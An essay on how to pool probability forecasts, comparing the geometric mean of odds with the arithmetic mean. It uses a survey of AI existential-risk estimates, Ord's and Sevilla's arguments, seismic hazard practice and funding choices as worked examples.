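Bates surveyed 42 people concerned about AI, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. All respondents were asked for probabilities for six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's premises, and for the overall risk. Bates pooled the answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each of n probabilities into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back into a probability.

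| Step, assuming AGI exists and the steps above have happened | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
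| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then analyzed the survey the way Sandberg and colleagues had analyzed published estimates about extraterrestrials. In each of 5,000 runs, Bates drew one respondent's answer for every step, independently of the other steps. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%. The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of runs and above 35% in 7.6%.

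Bates and the essay's readers got six different figures for the overall risk from the same 42 people:

| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Pool the direct answers, apparently by geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Pool each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
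| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds tends to be further from 50% than the arithmetic mean. Most answers about single steps were above 50%, so it gave higher averages for the steps, and the product of those averages was 18.7%. Most of the 5,000 products were far below 50%, so it gave them a lower average, 1.6%. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from averaging after multiplying instead of before, though Bates presents it as the effect of uncertainty that other forecasters had ignored.

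With arithmetic means, it doesn't matter whether the answers are averaged before or after they are multiplied, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. When a reader pointed this out, Bates multiplied the six mean answers and got 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%, and attributed the small difference to missing answers.

Very low answers also affect the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. Suppose the average answer at one step is 50%, and one of the 42 respondents lowers their answer from 50% to 1%. The arithmetic mean of the final risk falls by about 2% of its value and the geometric mean by about 9%. If the new answer is 0.01%, the arithmetic mean still falls by about 2%, but the geometric mean falls by about 18%. When a reader asked about outliers, Bates reran the model without the lowest tenth of answers, and the 1.6% estimate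 rose to about 7%.

Drawing each step's probability separately also lowers the result. In one reader's example, an optimist gives each of six steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 99%, so their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Each step drawn separately | 2.6% | 0.1% |

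Someone who thinks one of these two people is right but can't tell which should say 47%. Bates accepted that correlated answers are the method's main weakness, but found only modest correlations in the survey and didn't think they overturned the conclusion. The correlations still affect the arithmetic mean, which rises from 9.65% to 17.3% when each respondent's answers are kept together.

### Averaging over possible worlds

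Suppose a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. Fair betting odds on heads are even, and the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1% is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is

√(0.99 × 0.01) = 9.9%.

If a coin's probability of heads is either 99% or 1%, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 9.9%. The same method gives tails 9.9%, so the two outcomes add up to about 20% instead of 100%. A reader raised this example against Bates, who replied that the essay averages odds, not probabilities. The geometric mean of 99:1 and 1:99 is 1:1, which gives the correct probability of 50%.

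But this works only because the example is symmetrical. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. Consider a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. A bettor who used the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 and should refuse. Yet if a thousand people took the bet, with a separate coin toss setting the risk for each, the event would happen about 250 times. Together they would win about $20,000 and lose about $15,000.

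If the simulation's runs represent possible worlds, the overall risk must be higher than 1.6%. The 7.6% of runs with a risk above 35% contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percentage points, on their own.

When the probability of an event is uncertain, the mean of its possible values, weighted by how likely each is, is the probability of the event. If a fair coin toss sets the chance of extinction at either 3% or 33%, the overall chance is 18%. Bates defends the claim that "means are misleading" with an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilizations or none, the mean is five billion, but finding none is no surprise. The analogy is a good warning about the mean of a count, but it doesn't apply to the mean of a probability.

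Bates replied that there was a reasonable case for either average, and that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. In the essay's example, a shop learns that people have 1.97 legs on average, orders trousers to match and sells none. Bates most wanted readers to remember that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

A risk can have a better than even chance of being below 3% and still average about 10%, just as the plant in the earlier example is probably sound but has an overall accident risk of 1%. The distribution contains information that the mean leaves out, but a funder who calculated expected losses using 1.6% instead of the distribution's mean of 9.65% would understate them by a factor of six.

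The runs also may not represent possible worlds. Suppose two respondents both answer 50%. One thinks the outcome is pure chance, like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Their survey answers are identical, but only the second respondent believes a low-risk world is possible. The 33.2% of runs below 1% therefore shows how often answers from different people multiply to a small number, and may be a poor estimate of the chance that alignment is easy.

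### Pooling people who know different things

Only one of the possible worlds a forecaster averages over can be real, but several experts can all be partly right, because each may have evidence the others lack.

Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1:9. Two experts each see a separate piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if the event won't happen. Each puts the odds at 1:90, or 1.1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put them at 1:900, or 0.11%. Any average of the experts' figures gives 1.1%, because it counts only one piece of evidence.

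Toby Ord gives an example in which averaging probabilities gives the wrong answer. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to players A, B and C, one card each, and you want to know whether C has the king. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that the chance is 50%. You now know that neither of them has the king, so C must have it, even though any average of their two estimates is 50%.

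These examples show why no formula can be right for every group of experts. But forecasters rarely know what evidence lies behind each figure, so they need some rule. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about the subject, hears probabilities of 1% and 10% from two experts, and can't tell which expert to trust. It favours the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%.

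The difference grows as the experts move further apart. If three experts give odds of 1:1000, 1:100 and 1:10, the geometric mean of odds is

(1/1000 × 1/100 × 1/10)^(1/3) = 1/100, or about 1%.

The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is

(0.10% + 0.99% + 9.09%) ÷ 3 = 3.4%.

If a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the three experts give these same odds for each, the difference between the methods grows from a factor of 3.4 to about 12. Bates's chain has six steps, although the answers for most of them varied less.

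### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling forecasts, partly because it has performed well in practice. Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions and found it more accurate than either the arithmetic mean or the median. A reader of Sevilla's argument then tested the methods on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, using scores for which lower is better.

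| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, recent forecasts count more | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median, recent forecasts count more | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean, recent forecasts count more | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The advantage is consistent but small, and giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the average. Some of the advantage may come from a bias in the data. The same reader noted that Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which favours any method that lowers small probabilities. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities scored slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, even though the probabilities it gives for an event happening and not happening don't generally add up to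 100%. In an older experiment by Seaver, the arithmetic mean did about as well, but most of the answers were between 5% and 95%, where the two methods seldom differ by much. These results don't show how well the methods work for risks of one in a thousand.

Sevilla also argues that taking the arithmetic mean discards what well-informed people know. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider lowers that to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage if the insider has strong evidence.

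The theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns new evidence. Suppose two experts give 10% and 1%, and both then learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds gives 25% whether we pool their forecasts before or after the update. The arithmetic mean gives 37% if we pool first and 31% if we update first, and this dependence on order looks like a flaw.

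But in a mixture, the evidence should also change the weights. If the experts' views are rival models, the new evidence was more likely under the one that gave the event 10%, so that model's weight rises from 50% to about 64%. With the new weights, the average of the updated forecasts is 37%, the same as pooling the forecasts before updating. A forecaster who uses arithmetic means consistently therefore doesn't have this problem.

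### Ord's objections

Ord doubts that any average can be a general default. Suppose you can choose between a prize worth 10 and a chance p of a prize worth 500, and two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities and about 5 if you use the geometric mean of their odds, so you should take it only if you use the arithmetic mean.

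If the more doubtful expert says one in a billion instead, the geometric mean becomes so low that you should refuse the gamble even if the prize is a thousand times larger. Ord finds this crazy, since another expert still gives you a 10% chance of winning. If one expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so you should refuse the gamble however large the prize is.

Some readers answered that good forecasters would rarely disagree so much unless one of them knew something decisive. Ord replied that scientists often report figures as low as one in a trillion without allowing for the chance that their model is wrong, as in the collider case. Anyone pooling such a figure should first correct it for possible errors, because the geometric mean gives the most extreme number so much influence.

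Ord's other example has two experts who put an institution's yearly chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of these chances implies an expected life of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of the odds implies about 100. But if the experts are equally likely to be right, the expected life is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, which is 505. As with the century of accidents at the plant, one should calculate the quantity of interest for each possibility and then average the results.

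Sevilla came to agree that the arithmetic mean is right for forecasts based on mutually exclusive assumptions, but still favored the geometric mean of odds for experts who have each weighed everything they know. That division seems sensible. In the earlier example, a forecaster should report 3.4% if the three figures come from rival models, and something nearer 1% if they come from three good forecasters with different evidence.

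A forecaster sometimes has to use both kinds of average. One reader of Bates's essay suggested pooling the experts' estimates of each parameter by the geometric mean of odds, keeping a distribution around the result, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the final risk. With this method, she still has to model any dependence between the parameters.

If experts hold separate evidence, even the geometric mean of odds may be too moderate, as with the two experts who each said 1.1%. Some researchers "extremize" the pooled forecast by raising its odds to a power above 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 1:100 become 1:1000. Extremizing improved accuracy in Satopää and colleagues' data, but a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse on the Metaculus questions. For a rare catastrophe, the choice of power can change the answer tenfold, and we have no record of similar events to estimate the right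 power from.

### Mean and median in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have had a similar argument. To design a dam or a nuclear plant, they need the yearly chance that shaking at the site will exceed a given strength. Seismologists disagree about how often faults slip and how quickly shaking fades with distance, so engineers use a logic tree, a mixture whose branches are rival models that each give their own yearly chance.

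In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued against relying on the mean of the branches, because a few extreme branches with small weights can dominate it. They preferred to choose a percentile explicitly, based on how much confidence the design requires. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied the same year that the mean is the right basis for decisions about risk.

Suppose the annual chance of severe shaking is 1 in 100,000 in branches with 90% of the weight and 1 in 1,000 in branches with the other 10%. The median and the 85th percentile are both 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 9,200, or about 11 times the median. If shaking twice as strong is ten times rarer in every branch, a design based on the mean has to withstand shaking about twice as strong as one based on the median.

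Abrahamson and Bommer's worry is reasonable if the 10% is mostly a guess, because lowering it to 1% would cut the mean by more than four-fifths. But percentiles also depend on the weights, and they can change more abruptly than the mean. If the weight on the dangerous branches rises from 14% to 16%, the 85th percentile jumps from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, while the mean rises by only 13%.

Means, unlike medians, also add up across many sites, so the dealer who priced accident contracts at the median would get the total expected loss wrong. The mean therefore seems better for comparing costs with expected losses, while a percentile suits a regulator who wants to know how confident the engineers are that the risk is below some limit.

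### When the spread changes what to fund

If a project removes the same share of the risk in every possible world, a funder needs only the mean risk to estimate the benefit. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point, however uncertain the 10% is. The spread matters when the project removes a larger share in some worlds than in others.

For example, one reader of Bates's essay described three ways to get a 10% risk. In the table, the proportional project removes a tenth of the risk in every world. The odds project multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.6, so it reduces the risk most in worlds where catastrophe is about as likely as not.

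| Possible risks and their weights | Proportional project saves | Odds project saves |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equal weights | 1.0 point | 3.75 points |
| 1% or 19%, equal weights | 1.0 point | 3.5 points |
| 0.1% (weight 90%) or 99.1% (weight 10%) | 1.0 point | 0.1 points |

If the two projects cost the same, the odds project is much better for the first two distributions and much worse for the last, where catastrophe is either almost certain or almost impossible. The mean is 10% in every row, so the funder can't use it to choose between the projects.

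The reader warned that the calculation assumes neither project can change which world we are in. The same warning applies to Bates's distribution. Suppose the dangerous world is one in which anyone can build AGI, including groups with no safety staff. A policy that kept AGI in the hands of careful developers would then change the weights. In the last row, moving five percentage points of weight from the dangerous world to the safe one would reduce the risk by almost five points. Before using a spread to choose projects, a funder therefore needs to know what makes the worlds differ and whether anyone can affect it.

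Bates also concludes from the spread that funders should pay to find out which kind of world we live in. In the survey, the most useful question for distinguishing low-risk from high-risk runs appeared to be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. As with the inspection at the plant, the value of finding out depends on being able to act differently in each case. Bates suggests that people might give up much of AI's economic benefit in a high-risk world but treat AI more like natural pandemics in a low-risk one.

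Even when the spread is known, a funding decision depends on more than probability. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. But they gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among risks. They may have thought that AI had less funding relative to its importance. In a follow-up survey about dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they gave the largest share to nuclear weapons.

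### What to publish

Forecasters don't know which decisions people will use their forecasts for. They should report the mixture probability first, because people need it for bets and expected losses, and then the spread, with the components and their weights. Seismic hazard studies commonly report several percentiles alongside the mean for the same reason.

The earlier forecast of the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year could be published in two sentences. The probability is about 8%, averaged over four accounts of how fixed computing power limits research, which give 18%, 11%, 0.5% and 0%. The account that gives 0% has a weight of 20%, and the others share the rest equally. A reader who would instead give that account a weight of 50% can calculate a new forecast of about 5% without rerunning anything.

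Readers can't work out the mean forecast from the median alone. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The published quartiles imply that their mean was at least 3.8%, but it was above 8% if the highest quarter of forecasts averaged 30%.

The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of average. Participants in the tournament also predicted one another's forecasts. Hadshar reports a median extinction risk of 0.24% among the fifth of AI experts who did this most accurately, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. That group had only five people, so the lower figure is weak evidence, but the difference shows why people who pool forecasts should state whose views they include and how much weight each has.

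Conditional forecasts are also useful components. The superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but they raised it to 1% when asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. For a reader who is confident that AGI will arrive by then, 1% is the better starting point.

The forecaster should also say whether the spread describes her own uncertainty or disagreement between people, which average she used, and whether she drew the inputs separately. For Bates's survey, the last two choices alone change the answer from 1.6% to 17.3%.
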